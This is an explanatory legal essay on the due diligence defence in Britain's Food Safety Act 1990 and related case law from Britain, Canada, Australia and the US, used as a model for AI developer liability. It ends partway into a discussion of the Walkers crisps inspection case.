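# Due diligence defences in food law as a model for AI liability

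## What is a due diligence defence, and how does it differ from strict liability and negligence?

A due diligence defence excuses a defendant who proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid breaking the law. A well-known example is in Britain's Food Safety Act 1990. A business that sells unsafe or misdescribed food commits an offence under the Act whatever it intended, but it escapes conviction if it proves this defence. The defence also exists outside food law. A set of 1989 regulations uses almost the same wording, under the heading *Defence in proceedings for contravening these Regulations*, and a 1992 Act has a section on the *Defence of due diligence* that also covers breaches by people under the defendant's control.

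Legislators could include the same kind of excuse in AI law. In autumn 2026, US officials favoured liability over new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Congress had rival drafts on whether reasonable care should excuse a developer. Under a Senate bill, liability would depend on whether the developer had set reasonable limits, while under a House draft a careful developer would still be liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

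### Offences and claims

A regulatory offence is a breach of a safety or trading rule, which a public authority prosecutes and a court punishes with a fine or, sometimes, prison. Speeding, polluting a river and selling impure food are typical. British judges created the category in the mid-nineteenth century so that prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind in petty cases, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), which also sets out the reasoning behind the due diligence defence. The penalties can still be severe. Nottinghamshire County Council's 2015 leaflet for food businesses, *Due diligence business information*, gives the maximum penalties under the Food Safety Act as an unlimited fine and six months in prison.

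A civil claim is a lawsuit in which an injured person seeks compensation. One event can lead to both a prosecution and a civil claim. Suppose a shop sells a sandwich labelled nut-free that contains peanut, and a customer ends up in hospital. The council may prosecute the shop, and any fine goes to the state. The customer may also sue the shop for damages to compensate for lost earnings and pain.

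The due diligence defence in food law can protect a careful company from a criminal conviction, but it does not block a customer's lawsuit for compensation. Much of the AI debate is about such lawsuits, so anyone who borrows the defence for AI has to decide whether it will apply to prosecutions or to lawsuits. Applying it to lawsuits would be a much bigger concession to companies, because it could leave injured people without compensation.

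### Strict liability, negligence and the burden of proof

Strict liability is responsibility for a breach or harm without proof of intent or carelessness. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and the claimant normally has to prove that failure. In the sandwich case, a customer suing under strict liability would have to show only that the sandwich contained peanut and that the peanut caused the illness. Under negligence, the customer would also have to show that the shop failed to take reasonable care, for example by using one knife for everything when a careful shop would have kept two.

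The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the court on a point, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is unclear. A prosecutor must prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant relying on due diligence need only show that its account is more likely true than not, a standard that English and Canadian lawyers call the balance of probabilities and Americans call the preponderance of the evidence. According to guidance from the Australian Attorney-General's Department on a provision under which a company must "prove" due diligence, the company bears the legal burden, so merely raising a doubt is not enough.

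Lawyers disagree about whether "strict" liability leaves room for an excuse. Canadian judges use "strict liability" for offences that allow a defence of reasonable care and "absolute liability" for offences that allow none. In *Hin Lin Yee and Another v. HKSAR* (2010), the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal also used "absolute" for offences with no excuse, while noting that some people loosely call those strict too. Below, "strict liability" covers both kinds, and "with no excuse" marks the harsher one.

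The Canadian usage comes from the Sault Ste. Marie case. The city had hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish, and the contractor dumped it near a creek and polluted the water. The contractor was convicted, and the remaining question was whether the city was also guilty. Justice Dickson, writing for the Supreme Court, objected that judges had too often seen only two options, requiring the prosecutor to prove a guilty mind or convicting on the act alone. He added an intermediate option, in which the prosecutor must prove the act but the defendant is acquitted if it proves that it took all reasonable care. The case had not been tried on that basis, so the court ordered a new trial.

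Dickson took two arguments for the no-excuse rule seriously. The first was that people may take more precautions if they know that a mistake will not excuse them. He questioned whether a person who already takes every reasonable precaution would take more because care is no defence, and added that there was no evidence that the rule produced greater care. However, he also cited no evidence that a defence preserved as much care. The second argument was that proving fault in every petty case would overwhelm the courts. He replied that judges already hear evidence of care when they decide the sentence, so they may as well hear it when they decide guilt. His strongest argument was fairness. Fines of $20 or $25 had grown to thousands of dollars, with prison possible for a second offence, and he thought it wrong to punish blameless people on that scale.

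### Four rules on one scale

Liability rules range from making a company pay for every harm it causes to excusing it for meeting formal requirements. One rule is strict liability with no excuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation from a group that campaigns on AI risk, applies this rule to catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI. A second rule is strict liability with a due diligence defence, as in food law. A third is negligence. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki, has a negligence provision that requires the claimant to prove that the developer failed to exercise reasonable care.

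The fourth is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets conditions listed in advance. For instance, a legislature might bar lawsuits against a developer that has published a safety plan and passed an outside audit. The legislature or a regulator decides beforehand which precautions are enough, and the court only checks whether the company met the conditions, whereas under a due diligence defence the court itself judges afterwards whether the precautions were good enough.

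The table treats all four as rules for a civil claim to make them easier to compare. In a prosecution, the company would be convicted wherever the table shows it bearing the loss.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | What the company must prove to escape | Who bears the loss if nobody can tell whether the company was careful | Who bears the loss if everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no excuse | The harm and its cause | Nothing helps; care is no answer | Company | Company |
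| Strict liability with a due diligence defence | The harm and its cause | That it took all reasonable precautions | Company | Victim |
| Negligence | The harm, its cause and the company's lack of reasonable care | Nothing | Victim | Victim |
| Safe harbour | Whatever the underlying rule requires | That it met every listed condition | Victim, if the company met the conditions | Victim, if the company met the conditions |

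Suppose an AI product is known to have caused harm in a hundred cases. The evidence shows that the company was careful in twenty and careless in twenty, and is inconclusive in the other sixty. Under strict liability with no defence, the company pays in all hundred. With a due diligence defence it pays in eighty, because it can prove its care in only twenty. Under negligence it pays only in the twenty where its carelessness can be proved. If a safe harbour is added to negligence, and the company met the listed conditions in half of those twenty cases, it pays in ten.

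The defence and negligence give different results in sixty cases, all of them cases where the evidence leaves doubt about whether the company was careful. If perfect records showed that it had been careless in thirty of the sixty, it would pay in fifty cases under either rule. A due diligence defence is in this sense negligence with the burden of proof reversed. Dickson described it in much those terms, borrowing the phrase "half-way house" from the English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams. How much the reversal matters depends on how often the evidence is inconclusive.

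The safe harbour is a little hard to place on the scale because it can only reduce liability under the ordinary rule, and how much it does so depends on its list of requirements. A short, easy list protects careless companies, while a long and demanding one may protect hardly any. A company that misses one item is back under the ordinary rule.

### Why the burden matters when the facts lie inside the company

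Dickson placed the burden on the defendant because normally only the defendant knows what it did to prevent the breach, and so only it has the "means of proof". He thought this especially true of pollution by a large and complex corporation.

The same reasoning might carry over to AI. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as sending emails and making payments on its own, sends a customer's rent to a fraudster. The customer can prove the payment with a bank statement. To prove carelessness, the customer would need to know which tests the company ran, how the agent did on them, whether an engineer had warned about this kind of fraud, and why the managers released the product anyway. The company holds all of this information. Civil courts can order it to hand over documents, which helps, but the customer has to pay for the search and know what to ask for. If the company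 bears the burden of proving it took care, it has to produce the records itself, and it loses if it kept none.

The reversed burden of proof covers only whether the defendant took enough care. Under every rule in the table, the victim still has to prove that the product caused the harm, and with AI this may be harder than proving a lack of care. A rule about precautions does not help a person who cannot show which system wrote a fraudulent message, or whether a human altered it first.

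One objection to reversing the burden of proof is that it offends the presumption of innocence, since a court may convict a defendant who was careful but could not prove it. Dickson replied that the presumption protects people accused of true crimes, and he found it ironic to use it against the defence when the alternative was a rule with no defence at all. Canadian lawyers continued to dispute this after 1978. The objection is much weaker in a civil claim, because nobody faces a conviction.

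A more practical worry is that a small firm may take care but struggle to prove it because it wrote nothing down. The Nottinghamshire leaflet advises firms to write down their system and record training and checks. The standard also varies with the size of the business and the risk of the product, which eases the burden on small firms but does not remove it. A court would not expect a small baker to run the quality system of a national bakery.

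### Developers, fine-tuners and deployers

Like food, an AI model passes through several hands before it reaches the consumer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often adapt general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to particular uses. Three roles matter for liability.

A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it. A fine-tuner is a company that trains an existing model further for its own purpose. For example, a small software firm might take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters others can download, run and alter, and train it on thousands of tenancy agreements until it drafts leases well. A deployer is a business that uses an AI system in its work or offers it to customers, such as a letting agency that puts the lease-drafting tool on its website.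 The three are roughly like a miller, a baker and a café, except that one company may hold more than one role. OpenAI, for instance, is also a deployer when it offers ChatGPT to the public.

If the tool drafts an unlawful lease and a tenant loses money, any of the three may have made the mistake. Legal experts quoted by Stanciuc think it is unclear under current US law whether the company that built the model or the business that used it is to blame for an AI agent's conduct.

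Canadian judges have dealt with similar chains by looking at who had control. In the Sault Ste. Marie judgment, Dickson asked whether the defendant could and should have controlled the activity at the point where the pollution happened. A householder who pays for rubbish collection is not responsible if the collector tips it in a river, but a large corporation that gives its industrial waste to a small local contractor with no experience of such work is probably in an entirely different position.

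In *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2023), a Supreme Court of Canada case, Ontario had prosecuted a city after its contractor's employee killed a pedestrian while reversing a road grader through an intersection with no fence and no signaller. Justice Martin held that the prosecutor did not need to prove that the city controlled the work to establish a breach of the workplace safety statute. The city could instead raise its lack of control later, when it tried to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps. Applied to AI, that approach would put the letting agency in breach along with the developer, and the agency would have to prove its lack of control as part of its defence. The approach is contested even in Canada. Four of the eight judges supported it and four would have allowed the city's appeal, so the ruling of the court below stood.

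## How does the defence in food law work, clause by clause?

The British defence depends on sections 20 and 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990*, both still in the Act in August 2026. Section 20 lets a prosecutor charge whoever caused a breach, even if someone else sold the food. Section 21 contains the due diligence defence, with shorter versions for some businesses that neither made nor imported the food.

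Suppose a factory labels haddock pies as cod, and a corner shop sells one. Section 14 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* makes it an offence to sell food that is "not of the nature or substance or quality demanded" to the purchaser's prejudice, meaning disadvantage. Stratford-on-Avon District Council's *The Food Safety Act 1990*, a copy of a Food Standards Agency guide for businesses, uses haddock sold as cod as its example of the wrong "nature". Food with an insect in it is of the wrong "substance", and a stale cake is of the wrong "quality". Section 14 does not mention intent, so the shop has committed the offence even if it believed the label. The shop also cannot argue in its defence that the buyer was a council inspector who wanted the pie only for analysis. Section 15 covers false or misleading labels and advertisements.

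Selling unsafe food was originally an offence under section 8 of the same Act. *The General Food Regulations 2004* replaced that offence from 1 January 2005 with one of breaking the European rule against putting unsafe food on the market. Wales and Scotland still use those regulations, which apply sections 20 and 21 to the new offence. England has had its own version since the end of 2013.

### Section 20: charging the person at fault

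Where one person's offence "is due to an act or default of some other person", that other person is guilty as well. The prosecutor may charge that person whether or not anyone prosecutes the seller. In the fish pie case the factory's label caused the shop's offence, so the council could charge the factory, the shop or both, even though the factory never dealt with the customer.

"Some other person" could be a supplier, a warehouse that muddled two deliveries, or an employee who loaded the wrong roll of labels. Anyone charged through section 20 can also use the due diligence defence, because it covers offences under all the earlier provisions in the same Part of the Act. If the factory proves that its fish merchant deceived it despite proper checks, blame can move further up the chain to the merchant. If everyone in the chain proves diligence, the court convicts nobody, even though a customer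 ate the wrong fish.

### Section 21(1): the general defence

Section 21(1) of the *Food Safety Act 1990* applies "in any proceedings for an offence", so it covers only prosecutions, and other rules govern compensation. The person charged must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that he both "took all reasonable precautions" and "exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence.

Lawyers usually treat precautions and diligence as separate requirements. Precautions are the system a business sets up, and diligence is the work of making sure that people follow it. As precautions, the pie factory might require its merchant to certify the species of each delivery and send a sample to a laboratory every month. If nobody read the laboratory reports, the factory took precautions but was not diligent.

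The word "all" in "all reasonable precautions" makes the test strict. A factory that took nine reasonable precautions but omitted a tenth fails it. The word "reasonable" limits that strictness, because a business can omit a precaution that costs far more than the risk justifies and still meet the test.

Two further phrases narrow the defence. The care must have been aimed at avoiding "the commission of the offence", so good hygiene does not help a factory accused of selling the wrong fish. It must also have covered offences "by himself or by a person under his control", so an employer has to show that it took steps to prevent its staff from breaking the law, and cannot simply blame the employee who did.

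According to Stratford-on-Avon District Council's guide, the defence is meant to balance consumer protection against the right of traders not to be convicted of an offence they took all reasonable care to avoid. The guide adds that this "should" encourage businesses to take responsibility for their products, which is a hope rather than a finding.

### Sections 21(2) to 21(4): sellers who did not make or import the food

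Section 21(2) allows for sellers who cannot test what they sell, such as a corner shop selling a sealed fish pie. It covers a person charged under section 14 or 15 who neither prepared the food nor imported it into Great Britain. Such a seller "shall be taken to have established" the general defence in section 21(1) if it meets the conditions of either section 21(3) or section 21(4). The court then checks those conditions instead of judging the seller's precautions as a whole. A seller who does not meet them can still rely on section 21(1).

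Both lists first require the seller to prove that the offence was due to the act or default of another person who was not under the seller's control, or to reliance on information from such a person. A shop whose own assistant swapped the labels therefore cannot use either list.

Under section 21(3), the seller must also prove that it carried out all reasonable checks, or that it was reasonable to rely on checks by the person who supplied the food. Nor must it have known of the offence or had any reason to suspect it. Read literally, the provision on suppliers' checks covers only those by whoever sold the food to the shop. If the shop bought the pies from a wholesaler, the factory's laboratory tests do not count as the wholesaler's checks, although they may well help to show that the shop behaved reasonably.

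Section 21(4) does not require any checks. It is open only to a seller who did not sell the food under its own name or mark. The seller must prove that it did not know of the offence and could not reasonably have been expected to know. This test is slightly easier to meet than the knowledge test in section 21(3). If a customer had complained that last week's cod pie tasted odd, the shop might have had a reason to suspect something, but it could not reasonably have been expected to know that the pie contained haddock.

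| Business charged over the haddock pie | Defences open to it | Must it prove checks on the food? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory that made the pie | 21(1) | Yes, as part of all reasonable precautions |
| Company that imported the pie | 21(1) | Yes, as part of all reasonable precautions |
| Supermarket selling the pie under its own name | 21(1) or 21(3) | Yes, its own reasonable checks or reasonable reliance on its supplier's |
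| Corner shop selling the pie under the factory's brand | 21(1), 21(3) or 21(4) | No, if it uses 21(4) |

How much a shop must do therefore depends on whose name is on the packet. The Act does not give a reason, but a plausible one is that a supermarket selling a pie as its own usually chose the factory and agreed the recipe, so it can ask for tests. Customers also buy the pie partly because they trust the supermarket. The same distinction would matter to a company that sells another developer's AI model under its own brand.

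Importers cannot use the easier lists of conditions for the defence, even if they never open the box. Stratford-on-Avon District Council's guide warns them that they cannot rely solely on warranties from someone beyond the reach of the British courts. This fits with section 20, which lets the council prosecute a British factory that is at fault in place of the shop. The council would struggle to prosecute a factory in another country, so the importer is the nearest business it can reach.

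As first passed, the *Food Safety Act 1990* also let sellers of unsafe food use the easier lists, because section 21(2) referred to section 8. The 2004 regulations abolished the section 8 offence and deleted that reference, but applied the same lists to the new unsafe food offence. So a shop still has to prove much the same things, under a different law.

### Section 21(5): telling the prosecutor who was at fault

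A defendant who blames someone else, or relies on information from someone else, must give the prosecutor written notice, including any information the defendant then has that identifies or helps to identify that person. The notice is due at least seven clear days before the hearing, not counting the day of the notice or the day of the hearing. If the defendant has already appeared in court over the offence, it must also arrive within one month of that first appearance. The guide presents the two deadlines as alternatives, but the Act joins them with "and". A defendant who misses a deadline needs the court's permission to use the defence.

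Every seller who uses section 21(3) or 21(4) has to give this notice, because both defences depend on another person's fault or information. The corner shop cannot wait until the trial to name the factory, because by then the council might have lost the chance to collect samples or to charge the factory under section 20.

The duty covers only information that the defendant has, so a shop that does not know where a pie came from has little to disclose. However, it may be committing a separate offence, because Article 18 of the European food regulation, which the 2004 regulations enforce, requires food businesses to be able to identify their suppliers.

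Section 22 adds a defence for publishers. A newspaper that carries an illegal food advertisement escapes conviction if it published the advertisement in the ordinary course of business and had no reason to suspect that doing so was an offence.

### What the 1990 Act replaced

Before 1990, a seller of defective food had a narrower defence. Under section 113 of the Food and Drugs Act 1955, as summarised in Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, the seller was liable unless it proved that the breach was another person's fault and had that person brought before the court. The seller also had to prove its own diligence. A careful business that could not bring the person at fault to court therefore could not use the defence.

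In 1974 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the conviction of Smedleys, a canning company, after a shopper found a caterpillar in a tin of its peas. The company had produced about three and a half million tins that season, and the magistrates accepted that it had taken all reasonable care. But the only defence available was that the caterpillar was an unavoidable consequence of the process, and the Lords held that it was not.

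Another old defence was the supplier's written warranty, which survived in section 102 of the Food Act 1984. A seller escaped liability if it had bought the food with a written promise that it was lawful to sell, had no reason to believe otherwise, and sold it in the same state. The seller did not have to check anything. In the House of Lords debate on the 1990 Act, one speaker said that retailers generally regretted losing this defence, and thought the new due diligence clause attempted a "fair balance between the parties" (Hansard, 1989).

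Supermarkets with their own labels lost more than shops selling other firms' brands. The supermarkets now had to make checks or show why it was reasonable to rely on someone else's checks, while the shops could use section 21(4), which requires neither checks nor a warranty.

The new wording came from other consumer laws. Section 24 of the Trade Descriptions Act 1968, which dealt with false descriptions of goods, already contained the phrase about all reasonable precautions and all due diligence, and provided for a seven-day notice. That defence was narrower because the trader also had to prove that the offence was due to a mistake, an accident, another person or some other cause beyond its control. Section 21(1) dropped that requirement, so a food business can succeed without explaining how the breach happened. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 had a similar defence for sellers of dangerous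 goods, based on "all reasonable steps" and all due diligence.

Ministers proposed a due diligence defence for food law in 1982, with the Trade Descriptions Act as a model. The trade journalist Lyddon connects the defence to public alarm over listeria in cheese, salmonella in eggs and botulism in yoghurt, but those scares came at the end of the 1980s. They may explain why Parliament passed a new food law when it did, but they do not explain the defence very well. Despite the earlier proposal, Wheelock (1991), in *Initial Impact of the Food Safety Act*, called the defence the Act's "significant innovation" and expected that many food businesses would have to take positive action to stay within the law.

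### England's 2013 regulations and the Law Commission's proposal

In England, unsafe food and poor hygiene now come under *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013*. Regulation 11 serves the same purpose as section 20, and regulation 12 repeats section 21 almost word for word, including the notice to the prosecutor. The general defence covers every offence in the regulations, but the two easier lists cover only the sale of unsafe food and breaches of the rules on exported food. A restaurant prosecuted over mice in its kitchen therefore cannot use them and has to prove that it took all reasonable precautions.

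A British defendant has a due diligence defence only if the law that creates the offence includes one. In 2010 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, consulted on changing this. Its paper, *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts*, proposed letting courts apply a due diligence defence to any statutory offence that did not require proof of fault. The defendant would have had to prove the defence. The Commission preferred a test of due diligence "in all the circumstances", but also asked whether to use the stricter formula of all reasonable precautions and all due diligence. Parliament has not given courts this power.

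### Canada, Australia and the United States

Canadian courts already apply much of what the Law Commission proposed. Under *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie*, the 1978 Supreme Court judgment on the polluted creek, courts presume that a regulatory offence allows a defence of reasonable care unless the legislature has clearly excluded it. A defendant can also succeed by proving that it reasonably believed in a mistaken set of facts that, if true, would have made its conduct innocent. In 1991 the same court rejected, by five votes to four, a constitutional challenge to placing this burden of proof on the defendant.

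The defence of reasonable mistake would suit the corner shop, which believed the label on the pie. It plays a similar part to section 21(4), but a Canadian judge has no list of sellers to treat more leniently. The shop has to persuade the judge that its belief was reasonable, and the name on the packet is only one of the facts the judge considers.

Australia's states have food acts with largely common provisions. In New South Wales, section 26 of the Food Act 2003 uses the British formula, under which the defendant has to prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The section also includes a list much like Britain's section 21(3). Under that list, the seller must have carried out reasonable checks or reasonably relied on the supplier's checks, must not have imported the food, and must have sold it in the condition in which it bought it or made no change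 that caused the breach. Australia has no equivalent of section 21(4), so a shop selling another firm's brand still has to show that checks took place or that relying on the supplier was reasonable.

Another difference from the British section is that, in New South Wales, a business required to have a food safety programme satisfies the defence if it proves that it complied with a programme that met the regulations. Other businesses can prove that they complied with a documented scheme, such as an industry code of practice, that was designed to manage food safety hazards and based on national or international standards. This brings the defence closer to a safe harbour, because the business knows beforehand what will be enough. It also makes the quality of the scheme matter more, because a business that faithfully follows a code of practice is excused even if the code has a gap.

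The United States is much harsher towards companies. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded food, and reasonable care is no defence for the company. The Supreme Court extended this to individuals in *United States v. Dotterweich* in 1943. Joseph Dotterweich ran a small firm that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted him, and the Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It held that anyone with a responsible share in the transaction could be guilty, even without knowing of any wrongdoing.

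*United States v. Park* (1975) set out the limits of that rule. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to Park, and found signs of them again when they returned. Park testified that he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted and did not see what more he could usefully have done. The trial court fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. The government had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so.

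The Court recognised only one excuse, that the manager was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. The manager has to produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. The American excuse is therefore easier to prove than the British one, but it covers far fewer people, since a manager who took great care can still be guilty if he had the authority to do more. In Britain, section 36 of the Food Safety Act requires a prosecutor to prove consent, connivance or neglect to convict a company's director or manager.

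American law still has a defence that Britain abolished in 1990. A seller who received food in good faith avoids criminal penalties if it holds a signed guaranty from a supplier resident in the United States that the food is not adulterated or misbranded. The corner shop selling haddock pie would be protected in the United States if it held this guaranty, but would not need one in Britain.

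## Which precautions have courts accepted, and which have they rejected?

The *Food Safety Act 1990* does not list the precautions that count as reasonable, so a food business has to learn from decided cases what will satisfy a court. Most of the well-known cases are not about food. They were brought under laws on product safety, weights and measures, and trade descriptions, which contain much the same defence, and they concern toys, pencils, coal, used cars and a dog.

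Oxfordshire County Council's *Examples of previous court cases*, a guide for traders, summarises twelve cases on the due diligence defence. The defence succeeded in four and failed in eight. None was a prosecution under food law, though one concerned underweight bags of crisps. These figures don't show how often the defence succeeds overall, since the cases that lawyers remember are usually the doubtful ones. The council advises traders to look for common principles rather than rely on any single decision.

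Magistrates or a jury decide as a question of fact whether precautions were good enough. A higher court steps in only if no reasonable bench, applying the right test, could have reached the same answer. In *Naish v Gore* (1971), Lord Widgery left an acquittal alone because the magistrates had heard some evidence of reasonable precautions and the decision was theirs to make. So a reported case in which the defence succeeded may show only that one bench was entitled to accept the precautions, though another might have rejected them.

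### Systems that staff failed to follow

In the leading case, a Tesco supermarket in Northwich displayed a poster in September 1969 offering giant packets of Radiant washing powder for 2s. 11d. (two shillings and elevenpence), a shilling below the usual price. The evening before a pensioner came in for one, the cut-price packets had run out, and an assistant had refilled the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the manager. The pensioner searched for a cheap packet, had to pay the full price and complained to an inspector.

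The House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971) records that Tesco had done a good deal to prevent this. It had sent the manager on a six-day course and a half-day course on the Trade Descriptions Act, and given him a manual with a section on the Act. A branch inspector, responsible for only six to eight stores, visited every week. An area controller with about 24 stores and a regional director ranked above the inspector. The manager had to check the special offers himself and record the checks in a book. On the morning of the complaint he had written "All special offers O.K." without looking at the soap shelf, and he filled in the entries for earlier days that week only after the inspector had called.

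The magistrates thought that Tesco had taken enough care but convicted it because the 1968 Act also required a trader to blame another person or some other outside cause, and they did not think that a company's own manager could be "another person". The Divisional Court, the panel of High Court judges that heard the appeal, upheld the conviction. It accepted that the manager was another person but held that Tesco had not been diligent, because its manager had not been.

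The House of Lords acquitted Tesco. It held that a company acts through its directors and the senior managers who run it, and that a shop manager who takes orders from above is not the company. The defence therefore depended on the care that those in charge had taken. In Lord Morris's words, they had to create a system that "could rationally be said to be so designed" that offences would be avoided.

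The judgment helps food businesses that rely on section 21(1), because an employee's mistake, even a manager's, does not defeat the defence if the company set up a good system and supervised it. They do not need the ruling on "another person", since section 21(1) has no such requirement.

Some MPs disliked the decision, and in Hansard (1971) one complained that nobody had imagined, when Parliament passed the Act, that a large concern could escape "simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister replied that the decision had not significantly affected consumer protection, and he proposed no change. Lord Reid had already answered the related criticism that the ruling favoured big employers over small shopkeepers. He said the store manager was the real equivalent of the small shopkeeper and could himself be prosecuted. This is only half convincing, because a shopkeeper who forgets to check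 a shelf has nobody below him to blame, while Tesco could blame a manager who had three layers of supervisors between him and the board.

Lord Reid also suspected that those who wanted careful employers convicted really feared that magistrates would accept thin evidence of care. He answered that magistrates who accepted "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it" would not be doing their duty.

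According to Oxfordshire County Council, courts accepted the defence in two 1984 cases where the employer had instructed or trained its staff. In *Westminster City Council v Turner Gow*, a driver delivered less coal than the customer had paid for. His employer had given every driver written instructions, displayed copies in the weighbridge office and checked loads at the weighbridge. The court accepted the company's defence because the driver had deliberately disobeyed his instructions, and he was convicted separately. In *Lewin v Rotherthorpe Road Garage*, a salesman misdescribed a used car's mileage. The garage had adopted a recognised code of practice, drawn up in consultation with the Office of Fair Trading, then the consumer protection body. It had trained its salesmen in the code and reminded them of it at regular meetings, which the court accepted as enough.

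A corner shop in Croydon also had signs, training and a record book, but it lost in the High Court in *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd* (2010). The court applied a defence for knife sales worded the same as section 21(1). In November 2008, two 15-year-olds working with council officers had bought a utility knife at the till without being challenged. The shop had traded for about 35 years with a clean record.

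Its precautions looked much worse on inspection. The signs were handwritten and most of them faced the staff. Training was by word of mouth, and nobody kept a record. The director regarded a utility knife as a tool and so had not put it behind the counter with the other knives. One assistant thought she refused about one sale a day, but she had made only one entry in the book for refused sales, so about 20 were missing. Another admitted that she and her colleague knew the boys were under age, but said she had assumed they were with an adult.

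The Crown Court listed these faults but acquitted, saying it was "just persuaded". The High Court sent the case back with a direction to convict, because those findings could not support an acquittal. Mr Justice Roderick Evans treated precautions and diligence as separate requirements, and held that diligence includes making sure the measures remain adequate for the risk.

He added that a business does not lose the defence merely because it improved its system after the offence, as the shop had done by starting to ask anyone who looked under 21 for proof of age. Otherwise, a company might put off improvements until its trial was over, for fear that they would count against it.

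### Mouldy food, old food and a sesame sandwich

The food cases also depend on whether a lapse was an isolated mistake or a sign that nobody was running the system. Kilhey Court Hotels faced ten charges over mould on two items of food and dirty kitchen equipment. According to a summary of the appeal by the United Nations environment agency (UNEP, 2004), the company did not dispute the facts. It pointed to its detailed procedures and its careful selection and training of staff, and it blamed two employees.

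The High Court thought that the company would have been acquitted if its notice to the prosecutor, which section 21(5) requires, had included both employees instead of only one. The court attributed the omission to a misunderstanding by counsel and quashed the convictions. According to LCCSA's *Kilhey Court Hotels Ltd v Wigan Metropolitan Borough Council* (2004), a note from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, the defence still fails if the fault lies with someone the defendant has not included in the notice, although the High Court can let the defendant add the name late. A company that blames its staff therefore has to find out exactly who was at fault.

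Selling food after its use-by date does not rule out the defence either. LCCSA's *Lincolnshire County Council v Safeway Stores plc* (1999) records that the supermarket had done this and could still rely on section 21.

The best-known recent success is Pret A Manger's. In November 2017 a student with a severe sesame allergy asked a server in its Bath shop whether a chickpea and mango chutney sandwich contained sesame. The server checked a shelf label instead of the shop's allergen guide, which listed sesame, and assured her that it did not. She went into anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction, but recovered fully. Pret was charged with one count under section 14 of selling food not of the substance demanded, and a jury acquitted it in May 2021 after a week-long trial, according to ITV News' *Pret A Manger not guilty of food offence after Bath woman's allergic reaction* (2021).

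Both sides agreed that the server should have used the guide, but they disagreed about why he had not. According to The Caterer's *Pret cleared of food safety offence following allergy trial*, the prosecutor told the jury that Pret's policies, training and documents were "all over the place" and that the server had believed he was following procedure. Pret's barrister called his failure to use the guide an error that even the best training could not prevent. A food safety expert described the training as "gold standard" and said the system met industry standards. The server had left the country, and solicitors had been unable to contact him since 2019, which made it harder to settle what he had believed.

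The jury accepted that Pret had taken all reasonable precautions and acted with all due diligence, according to *Pret a Manger acquitted at Bristol Crown Court*, a note from 6KBW, the chambers of one of Pret's barristers. Juries do not give reasons, so it is not known which evidence persuaded this one. The verdict shows that the defence can succeed even when an employee breaks a clear rule and the result is a medical emergency.

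Tesco did much worse in a case over out-of-date food in Birmingham, described in the High Court's *R (Tesco Stores Limited) v Birmingham Magistrates’ Court* (2020). After a complaint in June 2015, an inspector found six expired items in one store. The council did not prosecute, and Tesco asked her to come back. When she returned in April 2016, she found 29 items, the oldest with a use-by date of 26 March. In June 2017 inspectors found 25 more at another store and 13 at a third. Tesco accepted that none of the 67 items found in 2016 and 2017 would have been on sale if staff had followed its detailed policies for checking dates.

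The inspector concluded that Tesco had substantially failed to implement, monitor and verify its own policies, and the dates support her conclusion. A good system can miss one packet, but if an item is 17 days past its date, 17 daily checks either missed it or were not made. That item was in a store where the council had already warned the company.

No court ruled on Tesco's due diligence defence. Tesco first pleaded not guilty on that ground, and also argued that the food was still safe to eat. It pleaded guilty in September 2020, after the High Court had rejected the safety argument. The following April a judge at Birmingham Magistrates' Court fined it more than £7.5 million, according to Hughes's *Mouldy fare and sour grapes*. The Grocer reported that this was five times the previous record for a food safety offence, although nobody had fallen ill. The judge still gave Tesco some credit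 for its policies when setting the fine. He put its culpability at "medium" because it had systems but had not followed them sufficiently, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *Tesco Fined £7.65m for selling out of date food*.

Small food businesses often have no such system. A 12-year-old girl with a tree nut allergy died in August 2023 after drinking a milkshake at a London café. Southwark Council had CCTV footage showing that the café's operator had not cleaned the blender after the previous milkshake, and he pleaded guilty in December 2024, according to the law firm Leigh Day (2025). He had made the drink himself, so he could not blame an employee for ignoring instructions.

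Allergen failures can also lead to charges far more serious than a food offence. In May 2016 a jury convicted a restaurateur of manslaughter after a customer who had told staff about his peanut allergy died from eating a takeaway curry. Three weeks before the death, a teenager had needed hospital treatment after a meal at another of his restaurants, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyer welcomes Court of Appeal decision in peanut allergy death case*. Due diligence was not the issue in that case, but a court judging what was reasonable would surely expect more of a business that had just received such a warning.

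### Can a company keep its records back for the trial?

After a customer found a piece of plastic in a packet of crisps, inspectors visited the Walkers Snack Foods factory in Leicester. A manager at first refused to let them onto the production line, and the company also refused to show them its factory records. Magistrates convicted Walkers of failing to give the inspectors reasonable assistance. On appeal, the company argued that inspectors had no right to see documents it meant to use for a due diligence defence.

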